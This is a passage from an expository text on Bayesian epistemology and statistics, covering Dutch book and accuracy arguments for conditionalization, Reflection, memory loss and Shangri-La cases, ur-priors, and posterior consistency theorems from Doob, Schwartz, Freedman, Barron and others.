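The opening bets depend on whether the planned posterior is above or below P(H | E), so the bookmaker must know this before the evidence arrives. A learner who had no plan and ends up at 0.5 after learning E has not accepted a Dutch book. *What is conditionalization and why should we do it?* shows that some plans other than conditioning also avoid a Dutch book. Suppose the learner plans to move to either 0.5 or 0.7 on learning E, but leaves open which. Neither equals P(H | E), which is 0.6, yet no bookmaker can guarantee a profit, because the learner's bets are the same as those of someone who conditions on E and some further relevant fact. To show that a learner should actually condition, and not just plan to, a defender of conditioning needs extra assumptions, such as that a rational learner always has a definite plan and keeps to it.

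The possible pieces of evidence must also form a partition that the learner knows in advance. Gallow stresses that the theorems fail without this assumption, and the Monty Hall puzzle shows why. A prize is behind one of three doors, and a contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the prize is, then opens another door with nothing behind it. If the contestant plans to condition only on the fact that the prize is not behind the opened door, their probability for door 1 will rise from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever door the host opens. A bookmaker can therefore buy a ticket on door 1 from the contestant for 1/3 before the host opens a door and sell it back for 1/2 afterwards, so the contestant loses 1/6 for certain despite conditioning. "Not behind door 2" and "not behind door 3" don't form a partition, because both are true if the prize is behind door 1. The host's two possible actions, opening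 door 2 and opening door 3, do form one, and conditioning on either leaves the probability of door 1 at 1/3 if the host chooses at random whenever both doors are empty.

In Lewis's version, the learner and the bookmaker both become certain of the true member of the partition. But people misread instruments, and Rescorla points out in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* that the learner can then profit. If E is false but both are certain it is true, the bookmaker in the example refunds the first ticket and still buys a ticket on H for 0.5. If H is also false, the learner gains 0.45 overall. Rescorla repairs the argument by adding a refund clause to the last bet too, and by having the bookmaker offer that bet whatever the two parties come to believe. A learner who is certain that E is false will accept, because the bet then seems certain to be called off. The gains and losses now depend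 only on what is true, and the learner loses 0.05 in every case.

### The accuracy argument

In *Justifying conditionalisation*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) argue for conditioning on the basis of accuracy rather than money. They prove that conditioning has the highest expected accuracy of any updating plan when the expectation is calculated from the prior. Probabilities are more accurate the closer they are to 1 for truths and to 0 for falsehoods. A common measure is the squared error, which is (1 − q)² when a claim given probability q is true and q² when it is false. The argument requires a strictly proper measure, meaning that when expected scores are calculated from any probability distribution, that distribution has a better expected score than every other.

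The proof considers one possible piece of evidence, E, at a time. The learner's response to E matters only if E is true. Among the possibilities in which E is true, the prior probabilities are proportional to those in P(· | E), so the response with the best expected score under P(· | E) is also best under the prior. By strict propriety, that response is P(· | E). In the betting example, a learner who responds to E by adopting probability q for H has an expected squared error, given E, of 0.24 + (q − 0.6)². This is 0.24 if the learner conditions, which gives q = 0.6, and 0.25 if the learner moves to 0.5.

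The argument depends heavily on strict propriety. If inaccuracy were the plain distance from the truth, the expected error would be 0.6 − 0.2q, which is smallest at q = 1, so a learner whose evidence supported H to degree 0.6 would do best to become certain of H. Defenders of the argument take this as proof that plain distance is a bad measure. A sceptic may reply that they chose the measure to get the answer they wanted.

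The result is also only about expected accuracy. If E is true and H is false, a posterior of 0.5 is closer to the truth than 0.6. *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, by Briggs and Pettigrew, contrasts this result with the standard accuracy argument for obeying the laws of probability, in which the better beliefs are more accurate in every possible case. The paper proves a result of that stronger kind for conditioning. If a learner plans not to condition, some other prior and plan, scored together, are certain to be more accurate.

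In the running example, the possibilities are E with H, E without H, and no E, and the total error is the squared error before the evidence plus the squared error after it. A second learner also starts with P(E) = 0.5 but has P(H | E) = 8/15 and updates by conditioning. This learner's total error is smaller than the first's by about 0.002 if E is true and by about 0.004 if E is false.

These arguments all concern plans, but Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew proposed an accuracy argument that applies after the learner has received the evidence E. The learner removes the possibilities that E excludes, weights the rest by their old probabilities, and picks the posterior with the best expected accuracy under those weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* shows that this posterior is P(· | E). Pettigrew later gave the argument up and then returned to it in *Reviving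 an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023). The argument avoids the gap between plans and actions, but removing possibilities and keeping the old weights is already most of what conditioning does, so someone who doubts conditioning has little reason to accept that step.

### Should a learner trust a future belief?

In 1984 Bas van Fraassen used the same kind of bet to defend a principle he called Reflection. A learner's probability for H, on the supposition that their future probability for H will be r, should be r:

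P(H | P_new(H) = r) = r

Averaging this over the possible values of r gives the martingale property, but van Fraassen's principle is hard to accept because it covers future beliefs however the learner comes by them. Suppose someone on the way to a party gives a probability of 0.3 to being fit to drive home. They think it equally likely that by midnight, after a few drinks, they will put it at 0.9 or still at 0.3. The drink would be responsible for the 0.9, so they don't treat it as evidence of fitness. Their probability given the 0.9 is therefore still 0.3, which violates Reflection but seems sensible.

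Yet the bookmaker can apparently profit. The bookmaker buys a ticket on fitness from the partygoer for 0.3, and the deal is cancelled unless the midnight probability is 0.9. If it is, the bookmaker sells the ticket back at midnight for 0.9. A side bet spreads the loss so that the partygoer loses 0.3 in every case. If the betting argument implies that it is irrational to distrust one's drunken judgement, it seems to prove too much, and its support for conditioning becomes suspect too.

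Rescorla replies that the partygoer's loss is not guaranteed, because the bookmaker has to know the midnight probability, and people can be wrong about each other's beliefs and even their own. The partygoer might reach 0.9, but the bookmaker might fail to notice and offer no second bet. The partygoer then makes a profit of 0.6 if they turn out to be unfit to drive. A learner who plans not to condition is still vulnerable, because Rescorla's repaired bets lose them money even when both parties are certain of something false. Rescorla also shows that a learner who conditions is safe from such bets even while violating Reflection. The betting argument for conditioning therefore does not also support Reflection, and Rescorla leaves open whether it succeeds even for conditioning.

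The reply works less well for someone whose beliefs can be observed directly. Rescorla grants that a learner who regards an error about their own probabilities as impossible may face a sure loss for violating Reflection, but considers this harmless because no such learner exists. Yet a partygoer with perfect access to the midnight probability would still have good reason to distrust it. The example suggests instead that a sure loss from bets made at two different times shows that the earlier and later beliefs conflict, but not which is at fault.

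Anna Mahtani offers a different defence in *Dutch books coherence and logical consistency*. As Rescorla describes it, a genuine Dutch book must lose the bettor money however one reinterprets the non-logical words in the bets, and the bets against violators of Reflection fail that test. Rescorla objects that people bet on propositions rather than on uninterpreted sentences. Mahtani's account also leaves unsettled whether the argument for conditioning succeeds.

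### Which changes of belief could be conditioning

Often nobody can state what a learner has learned, as with the glimpse of a coin in bad light. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, works out when the resulting change in belief could still be conditioning on some proposition, perhaps one the learner has no words for. Diaconis and Zabell had already found a very weak condition for a single change from one distribution to another. With finitely many possibilities, the change can be represented as conditioning as long as it gives no positive probability to anything that had probability zero before.

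Huttegger considers all the posteriors that the learner might adopt. One can represent the change from prior to posterior as conditioning exactly when the prior is a weighted average of these posteriors, with the same weights for every possibility. The representation pairs each possibility with a label for the posterior that the learner will adopt. The probability of each pair is the weight of that posterior times the probability that the posterior assigns to that possibility. Conditioning on a label then yields the corresponding posterior.

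A learner at 0.6 who will move to either 0.5 or 0.7 passes the test if the two are equally weighted, but one who will move to either 0.7 or 0.8 fails, because any average of those is above 0.6. The partygoer, who is at 0.3 and expects to be at 0.3 or 0.9, passes only if the 0.9 has zero weight, which would treat it as impossible.

Roughly, Huttegger takes failing the test as a sign that the change is not a response to learning. Passing is weaker evidence of learning, since a learner who tossed a coin to choose between 0.5 and 0.7 would pass without learning anything about H.

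### Correcting an old mistake

For a learner who makes no mistakes and forgets nothing, chaining gives the same result as conditioning the original prior on the total evidence. The results can differ if the learner makes a mistake. Suppose a learner starts at even odds and receives evidence that favours H by 4 to 1, but enters it backwards, as 1 to 4. The next evidence favours H by 2 to 1. Chaining gives odds of 1 to 2 for H, a probability of 0.33. Returning to the original prior and entering both pieces of evidence correctly gives odds of 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89.

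As long as the learner keeps chaining, the odds will stay 16 times too low. Four more pieces of evidence, each at 2 to 1, would bring them to 8 to 1, when they should be 128 to 1. A learner who knows which entry was wrong can multiply the current odds by 16 and carry on, but one who knows only that there was a mistake has to go back over the evidence.

Meacham explains in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* that the usual statements of conditioning don't require the correction. If the rule applies only from each belief to the next, it requires odds of 1 to 2 and preserves the mistake. If it applies between now and any earlier time, it requires 8 to 1 when counting from the start and 1 to 2 when counting from the mistaken belief, and no learner can do both. A weaker version only prohibits certain combinations of earlier belief, evidence and later belief. The learner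 has then broken the rule or will break it, but the rule doesn't specify how to recover. One can reasonably defend conditioning as a description of ideal learners, who never make such errors, but other learners then need a different rule.

Returning to the original prior does not help if that prior was faulty. Suppose a learner knows that a coin is fair but starts with a probability of 0.25 for heads. This violates what Lewis called the Principal Principle, which requires probabilities to match known chances. Recomputing from that prior would repeat the error each time, so the learner has to use the prior they should have had, which gives heads a probability of 0.5.

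### The road to Shangri-La

In 2003 the philosopher Frank Arntzenius described a case in which the learner makes no mistake. A traveller is going to Shangri-La, and its guardians toss a fair coin to choose the route: the path by the mountains if it lands heads, the path by the sea if it lands tails. When travellers arrive by the sea, the guardians replace their memories of the journey with memories of the mountains. They leave other travellers' memories alone. The traveller knows all this, and the coin lands heads.

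Before the toss, the traveller's probability for the mountain path is 0.5. It rises to 1 when they are on the path and see the mountains. They then walk through the gate, and nothing happens. They have learned nothing that counts against having taken the mountain path, and conditioning never lowers a probability of 1, so a chaining learner remains certain. Arntzenius holds that the probability should fall back to 0.5, because the traveller would now have the same memories whichever path they had taken.

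Returning to the original prior gives a probability of 0.5 for the mountain route only if the evidence is limited to what the traveller has now, an apparent memory of mountains. Both routes were certain to produce that memory, so its likelihood is 1 either way and the prior of 0.5 doesn't change. If the evidence is everything the traveller has ever observed, it includes the mountains, and the probability is still 1.

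Expected accuracy favours different plans depending on when the traveller makes them, so it does not settle the matter. In *Shangri La Variations*, Schwarz supposes that the gate removes all influence of earlier beliefs about the route, so that the traveller must arrive with the same probability q for the mountains whichever way they came. Before the toss, the best choice is q = 0.5, which has an expected squared error of 0.25, compared with 0.5 for certainty. But a traveller already on the mountain path knows that q = 1 will have no error, so they should plan for that and will regret having chosen 0.5 if they did so before the toss.

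Schwarz then imagines designing a robot whose memory of the route disappears at the gate, and argues that one should judge whether its beliefs are rational from a starting point that includes no contingent information. By that standard, the best design is a robot that arrives unsure which route it took. Schwarz accepts the odd consequence that the traveller on the mountain path should plan to update irrationally.

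### Forgetting and self-doubt

Ordinary forgetting raises the same problem. If someone sees a fair coin land heads and later forgets the result, conditioning would have them remain certain of heads, but a probability of 0.5 seems right. Skyrms described a system that would return to 0.5 without any special rule. It stores its original prior and a list of what it has learned, and calculates its current probabilities from both whenever it needs them. If an item disappears from the list, the probabilities return to what they would have been without it.

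Bradley (2020), in *Bayesianism and self-doubt*, adopts this idea as a rule for memory loss and extends it to learners who doubt their own reasoning. In an example from David Christensen, a scientist is confident on Sunday that a theory G is very probable if an experiment gives result E. On Monday the scientist learns E, and also that someone has slipped a drug into their coffee that disrupts the ability to judge explanations. The drug has no bearing on whether G is true, so conditioning leads to high confidence in G. Bradley thinks the scientist should go back to the earlier, lower probability, even if the drug has no effect on them. They still believe E, but they can't rely on any inference from it, which is almost the same as having forgotten it. (Bradley assumes that they can't rely on their memory of Sunday's judgement either.)

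Bradley doubts that accuracy arguments can support this rule, because a learner who expects their judgement to get worse would maximise expected accuracy by keeping their current probability fixed. The case for the rule rests instead on the idea that beliefs should match the information available at the time, which not everyone accepts. Meacham and Schwarz have argued elsewhere that the intuition about forgotten evidence conflicts with any rule that ties present beliefs to past ones. On their view, someone who wants to keep conditioning should give up the intuition.

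### Hypotheses that nobody had thought of

Suppose a scientist gives theory T a probability of 0.4 and theory U 0.6, and then hears of a third theory, V. Because the probabilities of T and U already add up to one, V starts at zero and conditioning will keep it there. One reply is that V previously had no probability, rather than a probability of zero, and that the scientist needs a separate rule for adding hypotheses. The simplest such rule gives V some probability and reduces the probabilities of T and U by the same factor.

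We still have to set the size of the share, and the old evidence ought to affect it. In 1915 Einstein found that general relativity accounts for an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. This rightly raised his confidence in the theory. But he was already certain of the anomaly, and conditioning on something with probability 1 leaves every other probability the same.

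A learner who adds a new hypothesis, V, can take the old data into account by returning to the original prior. Suppose V would have deserved 10% of that prior, with T and U splitting the rest 4 to 6, and the old data had a probability of 0.9 under V and 0.1 under each of the others. Multiplying and normalising gives V a probability of 0.5, T 0.2 and U 0.3. If the learner instead inserts V into the current posterior at 0.1, it stays at 0.1 because the old data are never used to update it.

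The calculation uses the probability of the old data under V, which the posterior over T and U does not contain. Prior sufficiency holds only for the hypotheses that the learner was considering when the data came in. The 10% is also hard to justify. It is supposed to be the probability V should have had before any data arrived, but whoever invented V may have designed it to fit the data, and nobody can observe what they would have thought of V without seeing the data.

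### Ur-priors

Meacham calls the general alternative to chaining ur-prior conditionalization. At each time, a learner with current evidence E should have the probabilities

P(H) = U(H | E)

where U is the learner's ur-prior. The last posterior does not appear in the formula, so a past mistake has no effect on what the learner should believe now. The rule has attractions beyond errors and forgetting. For instance, someone who looks at a clock and becomes certain that it is 9:00 should be certain a minute later that it is 9:01, which conditioning does not allow.

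Philosophers disagree about what U is, and the answer determines which problems the rule solves. The simplest reading is that U is the set of probabilities the learner started with. The rule then gives no guidance to anyone whose starting probabilities broke the laws of probability, or to an imaginary learner who has always existed and so never started. Requiring U to be the closest rational approximation to the starting probabilities avoids both problems, but it requires a measure of closeness and, if two approximations are equally close, a way to keep the learner from switching between them from one day to the next. Meacham examines three ways of formulating the rule and finds that each has drawbacks.

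Another reading requires only that some function U fits the learner's beliefs and evidence at every time. This reading assumes the least, but it gives the learner no way to correct a mistake. After the backwards entry in the earlier example, no single U fits the beliefs both before and after it, whatever the learner does later.

Meacham prefers to identify U with the learner's present evidential standards, which could be their dispositions to respond to evidence, their intentions, or their views about how one ought to respond. Standards can change, so on this reading a scientist may start to value simplicity more and rank theories differently without any new evidence. This reading also needs a requirement that the standards be rational, or as close to rational as possible. Without it, if U were just the learner's dispositions, the rule would require people to believe whatever they were disposed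 to believe.

### Learners who kept no records

A learner who chains may keep only the Beta(8,4) from the ten coin tosses and discard the results. If current evidence includes only the observations the learner can still retrieve, ur-prior conditionalization returns this learner to Beta(1,1) and loses the information from all ten tosses. Conditioning on everything ever observed would preserve that information, but the learner no longer has the results needed to do this. People are usually in the same position. Gilbert Harman pointed out that they don't keep track of the evidence for each of their beliefs, and argued that rationality doesn't require them to.

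One solution is to treat the stored posterior as evidence, like a report from someone else. Suppose a test comes out positive with probability 0.8 if H is true and 0.2 if H is false. A learner who began at even odds finds a stored probability of 0.2 for H, which implies that the result was entered as negative. If there is a 10% chance that the learner entered the result backwards, the probability of a negative entry is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 if H is true and 0.74 if it is false, so the learner should now give H a probability of 0.26. If the entry is as likely to be backwards as not, the two probabilities are equal and the learner returns to even odds. On this approach, the learner should return completely to the original prior only when the stored belief carries no information, as in Shangri-La.

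However, the learner needs a source for the 10% figure. Weatherson (2015), in *Memory, Belief and Time*, argues that always checking memory in this way leads to a regress, because people know how reliable memory is mostly by remembering it. Weatherson still believes that the Chicago White Sox won the 2005 World Series, but the belief no longer rests on a memory of finding out. On Weatherson's view, the win became part of the evidence in 2005 and has remained so. Memory preserves evidence, and a person need not infer the past from how things seem now.

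Weatherson supports this with a variation on Shangri-La. Visitors choose between two yeast spreads, Vegemite and Marmite. Those who choose Vegemite go by the mountains and keep their memories. Those who choose Marmite face the coin toss, and if it sends them by the sea, they arrive with false memories of the mountains and of having chosen Vegemite. Sati, a traveller who chose Vegemite, learns these rules on arrival. Suppose half of all visitors choose Marmite. Then of every four visitors, two truly remember choosing Vegemite and one has a false memory of doing so. If Sati's evidence is only her apparent memory, she should assign probability 2/3 to having chosen Vegemite. Weatherson thinks she knows that she did, and therefore knows that the guardians had no reason to alter her memory.

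Weatherson agrees that the original traveller can't rely on memory, because that traveller knows they faced the coin toss and so has a positive reason for doubt. Sati has no such reason, since only people who chose Marmite were ever at risk. But a visitor with false memories would reason the same way and be just as confident. Weatherson accepts that the two have different evidence, even though neither could tell from the inside which of them they are. Weatherson doesn't explain why a reason to distrust memory should take away evidence that memory has in fact preserved.

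## Convergence when the truth is among the hypotheses

Suppose a learner forgets nothing, conditions correctly on each new observation, and has the truth among their hypotheses. For a coin, the posterior will then almost always concentrate around the true probability of heads, θ. Starting from Beta(1,1), a learner who has seen h heads in n tosses has a posterior with mean (h + 1)/(n + 2) and a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√(n + 3)). As n grows, the mean approaches θ, because the frequency of heads does, and the standard deviation shrinks to zero.

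*On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) gives a general definition of this property, which statisticians call consistency. A prior is consistent at θ if, when θ is true, the posterior probability of every neighbourhood of θ tends to 1 for almost all sequences of data, meaning with probability one under θ. A fair coin could land heads one time in three forever, which would make the learner sure that θ is 1/3, but the probability of such a sequence is zero.

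### Doob's theorem

In the late 1940s the mathematician Joseph Doob proved that every Bayesian learner can be certain of converging to the truth if one of its hypotheses is true and different hypotheses give different probabilities to the data.

The proof starts by using the martingale property to show that the learner's probability for any hypothesis H, such as that the coin favours heads, must settle down. If a trader can buy and sell tickets on H at a price equal to that probability, then buying when the price falls below 0.4 and selling when it rises above 0.6 earns at least 0.2 per completed round. The trader can never be down by more than 0.4, the most an unsold ticket can have cost. By the martingale property, the learner considers every trade fair and so expects zero profit. The learner must therefore expect at most 0.4/0.2 = 2 completed rounds and give probability zero to an endless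 series of them. The same reasoning works for any other pair of prices, so the probability of H converges.

The posterior probability of H converges to the probability of H given the whole infinite sequence of tosses. That sequence determines θ, since the frequency of heads converges to θ, so the limit is 1 if H is true and 0 if it is false. This last step requires the hypotheses to differ in what they predict. In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) gives the example of someone who hears only the results of the tosses and so can learn the coin's bias but not whether it is a nickel or a dime.

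The theorem's weakness is that convergence is certain only according to the learner's prior. The posterior may never converge to the truth at some values of θ, as long as the prior gives the set of all such values probability zero. As Belot points out, a learner who starts out sure that θ is 1/3 satisfies the theorem but reaches the truth only if θ is 1/3. A flat prior also gives probability zero to any single value, so if θ is 0.75, Doob's theorem alone does not guarantee that a learner with a flat prior will find it. A stronger result holds when there are finitely many possible outcomes, as with coins and dice. In that case, a prior is consistent at θ exactly when it gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of θ.

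### Schwartz's condition

With infinitely many possible outcomes, positive prior probability on every neighbourhood of the truth is no longer enough for convergence. In the mid-1960s Lorraine Schwartz showed that it is enough if, for every δ > 0, the prior gives positive probability to the set of hypotheses whose KL divergence from the truth is less than δ.

To see why this works, divide the likelihood of each hypothesis by the likelihood of the truth, and call the result R. Dividing by a common factor changes nothing in Bayes' rule, so the posterior probability of a set of hypotheses A is

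P(A | data) = ∫_A R dΠ / ∫ R dΠ

where Π is the original prior and the lower integral runs over all hypotheses. For a hypothesis with KL divergence d from the truth, R shrinks at a rate of about e^(−nd) over n observations. Hypotheses very close to the truth therefore lose ground very slowly, and if they have any prior probability at all, they stop the denominator from falling fast.

Suppose a coin has θ = 0.75 and lands heads 750 times in 1,000 tosses. Every θ between 0.69 and 0.80 has a KL divergence of less than 0.01 from the truth, so its R is at least e^(−10). Every θ below 0.65 or above 0.85 has a divergence of more than 0.023, so its R is less than e^(−23). Under a flat prior, the outer values start with about seven times as much total probability as the inner ones, but each makes the data at least 440,000 times less probable than any inner value does, so the outer values' total posterior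 probability is less than 1 in 50,000.

The general proof must handle infinitely many distant hypotheses, some of which will fit the data well by luck. Schwartz's solution uses a statistical test, such as checking how many observations fall in some interval. Under a hypothesis that gives the interval the wrong probability, data that pass the test become exponentially unlikely as n grows. The numerator therefore falls exponentially, while the denominator eventually stays above e^(−τn) for every τ > 0, so the ratio goes to zero. The posterior then concentrates on distributions that give nearly the right probability to any given interval, a property called weak consistency.

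### How the posterior narrows

If a finite number of parameters describes the hypotheses and the likelihood varies smoothly with them, the posterior also approaches a normal distribution as the number of observations, n, grows. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which has precursors going back to Laplace in 1774, implies that the total variation distance between the two goes to zero. The normal distribution is centred on the value of θ that makes the data most probable, and its variance is 1/(n I), where I is the Fisher information. The Fisher information measures how sharply the KL divergence rises as θ moves away from the truth. The theorem also requires the prior to have a continuous, positive density around the true value, which must not lie on the edge of the allowed range.

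This happens because the log-likelihood near its peak is roughly a parabola, whose exponential is a bell curve. The parabola's curvature grows in proportion to n, so the bell curve narrows as n increases. Any smooth prior is almost flat over such a narrow range and has little effect.

For a coin, I is 1/(θ(1 − θ)). After 750 heads in 1,000 tosses, a learner with a Beta(1,1) prior has a posterior mean of 0.750 and a standard deviation of 0.014. A learner who expected mostly tails and started with a Beta(10,20) prior has a mean of 0.738. The two means differ by most of a standard deviation, but after 75,000 heads in 100,000 tosses they differ by less than a tenth of one. The theorem also implies that a 95% posterior interval contains the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments, though this can fail if every hypothesis is false.

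### An infinite die

The simplest setting in which consistency becomes difficult is a die with infinitely many faces, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each hypothesis assigns a probability to every face. Suppose the true distribution is geometric with parameter 1/4, so that each roll is the number of tosses a coin with θ = 1/4 needs to produce its first head. In 1963 Freedman constructed a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of this distribution, yet the posterior converges to the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4.

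This is a large error. The average roll is 4 under the truth and 4/3 under the hypothesis the learner comes to believe, and each roll favours the truth over that hypothesis by a factor of 9 on average (a KL divergence of 2.2). The posterior can still converge to that hypothesis under a simple prior. This prior gives half its probability to the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4 and spreads the rest over cut-off versions of the truth, one for each k. Version k has the right relative probabilities for faces 1 to k, rules out all higher faces, and has a prior weight proportional to e^(−2^k).

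A neighbourhood of the truth restricts the probabilities of only finitely many faces, so every neighbourhood contains all the versions with large enough k and has positive prior probability. But a single roll above k eliminates version k. After 1,000 rolls, the highest roll is typically about 25, so the surviving versions have a total prior weight of around e^(−33,000,000). The rolls have multiplied their odds against the wrong hypothesis by only about 9^1000, or e^2197, which is far too little to offset that. More rolls widen the gap, because the highest roll typically rises by one each time the number of rolls grows by a third, and each rise doubles the exponent in the prior weight.

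Schwartz's condition fails here because each cut-off version gives probability zero to rolls that will certainly occur, which makes its KL divergence from the truth infinite. Although the prior includes many hypotheses that are close to the truth on any finite list of faces, it includes none that are close on every face.

Freedman also found priors that are consistent whatever the truth is. One such prior comes from breaking a stick of length 1 at random and letting the length of the first piece be the probability of face 1. A random fraction of what remains is then broken off for face 2, and so on forever. A learner with definite opinions about the first hundred faces can keep them and use stick-breaking for the rest. Any prior therefore has a consistent prior close to it, and the two differ in details about high-numbered faces on which few people have an opinion.

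### Estimating a centre

Freedman had designed his prior to fail, and Bayesians tended to reply that nobody would use it. Diaconis and Freedman answered with a problem from ordinary statistics. Each observation is an unknown centre θ plus an error, and the distribution of the errors is also unknown, except that it is symmetric about zero. The learner puts a normal prior on θ and a Dirichlet prior on the error distribution. A Dirichlet prior extends stick-breaking to distributions on the whole line, and Diaconis and Freedman built theirs around the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails. The statistician Siddhartha Dalal had suggested Dirichlet priors for this purpose in 1979.

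In the counterexample, the true centre is 0 and the error density has three peaks, with the highest in the middle. For large samples, the estimate of θ is close to either γ or −γ, for some positive number γ, each with probability about one half. As data accumulate, the estimate keeps moving between the two and never settles at 0. The mean or median of the data would converge to 0.

The failure arises because, with this error density, the learner calculates almost as if the errors followed the Cauchy distribution. Diaconis and Freedman explain the result with errors that are always +a or −a, where a is greater than 1. Suppose a = 2. Under a Cauchy likelihood, an observation x contributes a factor proportional to 1/(1 + (x − θ)²). At θ = 0, every observation contributes 1/5. At θ = √3, about 1.73, an observation of +2 contributes 0.93 and one of −2 contributes 0.067, so the geometric average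 is 1/4 when the two are equally common. The correct centre, 0, therefore becomes less probable relative to ±1.73 by a factor of 1.25 per observation. The value +1.73 is favoured over −1.73 when +2 has come up more often than −2, and the reverse holds when −2 has come up more often. Each extra observation on one side multiplies the odds by about 14.

A Dirichlet prior generates only discrete distributions, so their KL divergence from a smooth true distribution is infinite and Schwartz's condition fails again. The estimate still converges if the true density falls away on both sides of a single peak. Diaconis and Freedman conclude that with very many parameters, arbitrary details of the prior can outweigh any amount of data, and they expect the same problem in large finite samples. They recommend testing a prior on imaginary data before using it. Someone who tried the three-peaked density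 would see the estimate jump from side to side and choose another prior.

### A failure that satisfies Schwartz's condition

In 1988, Andrew Barron gave an example in which Schwartz's condition holds but the posterior fails to converge to the truth under a stricter definition of convergence. The true distribution is uniform between 0 and 1. Half of the prior goes to densities that equal 2 on half of the interval and 0 on the rest. For each positive integer N, the interval is divided into 2N² equal pieces, and there is one such density for every way of choosing N² of them. The total weight for each N is proportional to 1/N², split equally among its densities.

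The other half of the prior goes to a smooth family with a parameter t between 0 and 1, where the KL divergence from the truth is t. The prior density of t is proportional to e^(−1/t). This gives every KL neighbourhood of the truth positive probability, but small ones get very little, and values of t below 0.01 have a total probability of about 10^(−47).

After n observations, a jagged density that equals 2 at all of them has a likelihood of 2^n, compared with 1 for the truth. When N is large, about one in 2^n of the jagged densities has this property, so their average likelihood is close to 1. Weighted by the prior, the jagged densities with N large enough for this contribute a total of roughly 1/n. A smooth density with parameter t typically has a likelihood of about e^(−nt) and a prior density of about e^(−1/t). The product is largest at t = 1/√n, where it is about e^(−2√n). After 10,000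 observations, this is about e^(−200), compared with roughly 1/10,000 for the jagged densities. Chance fluctuations sometimes favor the smooth densities, but the posterior probability of the jagged densities repeatedly returns to nearly 1.

Weak consistency still holds, because a density with very fine jags gives any interval almost the right probability. But however fine the jags are, the density's total variation distance from the truth is 1/2, because it gives probability 1 to a set of pieces whose true probability is 1/2.

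Bariletto and Walker (2025), in *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency*, argue that this kind of inconsistency should not worry anyone. They consider models in which no hypothesis's likelihood advantage over the truth exceeds a fixed bound per observation, at least among the hypotheses on which the posterior concentrates. In such a model, if Schwartz's condition holds and the posterior still fails in Barron's sense, it must keep returning to hypotheses that fit the data better than the truth by an exponential factor, e^(γn). The average of R over the whole prior can neither grow nor shrink exponentially, so the prior probability of those hypotheses must be close to e^(−γn), which offsets their advantage. In Barron's example, the advantage is 2^n and the share of jagged densities that have it is about 2^(−n).

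Bariletto and Walker conclude that a statistician could arrange such a match only by knowing the true distribution and building the prior around it. They point out that Barron's prior is consistent at every density in the model except the uniform one. They prove the matching condition. The view that no realistic prior would meet it by accident is a judgement, but a reasonable one, since Barron's prior is still the only known example of its kind.

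The argument does not extend to the infinite die or the location problem, because Schwartz's condition fails in both. The location problem is more troubling for a working statistician, because its prior came from practice and could be chosen without knowing the three-peaked density. Bariletto and Walker's theorem also does not cover models with unbounded likelihood ratios, including many of the flexible mixture models used to estimate densities.

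### When learners come to agree

Some Bayesians, de Finetti among them, deny that there is a true θ to converge to. They can still ask whether two people with different priors will come to agree. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that the two will agree if they start with the same view of which events have probability zero (mutual absolute continuity). The total variation distance between their forecasts of the entire future then goes to zero, and both people assign probability one to this convergence in advance.

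The proof again uses martingales. It divides the probability that one learner gave to the data so far by the probability that the other gave. Under the second learner's probabilities, this ratio is a nonnegative martingale, so it must converge. Because the learners agree on which events have probability zero, the limit is neither zero nor infinite. Once the ratio has almost stopped changing, the two learners must be giving nearly the same probabilities to whatever comes next.

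The learners who started at Beta(1,1) and Beta(10,20) meet the condition. Their forecasts of the whole future are still 0.33 apart after the 1,000 tosses and 0.035 apart after the 100,000 tosses. By contrast, someone who is certain that the coin is fair gives probability one to the event that the long-run frequency of heads is exactly 1/2, while the learner with the flat prior gives it probability zero. No finite number of tosses changes either probability, so their forecasts of the whole future stay at distance 1. If the coin is fair, however, their probabilities for the next toss do converge.

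Diaconis and Freedman show that, under mild conditions, a prior is consistent exactly when every other learner is sure of coming to agree with its holder in this weaker sense, on forecasts such as those for the next few tosses. Inconsistency is therefore a problem even for someone who thinks it is meaningless to talk of a true θ.

Vovk (2023), in *Convergence of opinions*, objects that the premise about probability zero is too demanding. Two forecasters might agree on everything except a pair of events, each of which has probability one in a million for one forecaster and zero for the other. The theorem of Blackwell and Dubins then does not apply. Vovk replaces the premise with a game in which a sceptic starts with one unit of money to bet against each forecaster, at that forecaster's own odds. He proves that the sceptic has a strategy which guarantees that either the two sets of forecasts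 converge in total variation, or the sceptic's money grows without limit against at least one forecaster, who is thereby discredited.

A single toss shows how the strategy works. One forecaster gives heads a probability of 0.75 and the other gives it 0.5. The sceptic bets on tails with the first and on heads with the second, in amounts that have the following effect:

| Sceptic's money, multiplied by | Heads | Tails |
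|---|---|---|
| Against the forecaster at 0.75 | 0.845 | 1.464 |
| Against the forecaster at 0.5 | 1.268 | 0.732 |
| Product of the two | 1.072 | 1.072 |

Each bet is fair at the odds given by the forecaster who accepts it, but the product rises however the coin lands. If the forecasters disagree this much for 100 tosses, the product exceeds 1,000, so the sceptic has at least 32 units from betting against one of them. If the disagreement lasts, the product grows without limit.

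The result holds for every sequence of outcomes, and the forecasters need not be Bayesians. But Vovk acknowledges that it contains no information about how long agreement will take. Agreement also doesn't imply truth, because two forecasters can agree by making the same mistake.

### Belot's charge of arrogance

Philosophers have often cited results like Doob's in defence of Bayesian learning, but Belot uses them as an objection. In his example, a learner sees an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s one bit at a time and has to judge whether it is periodic, meaning that it repeats one block for ever. Any finite string could be the start of a periodic sequence or a non-periodic one. Belot sets a low standard for success, requiring only that the learner's probability that the sequence is periodic eventually stays at or above 1/2 if it is, and below 1/2 if it isn't.

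Every prior fails on infinitely many sequences. A learner who treats the bits as tosses of a fair coin assigns probability zero to periodicity and is wrong about every periodic sequence. Belot is more interested in open-minded learners, whose verdict could still change in either direction whatever they have seen so far. One such learner puts half the prior on the fair coin and spreads the other half over a list of all periodic sequences, with 90% of that half on the first, 9% on the second, and so on.

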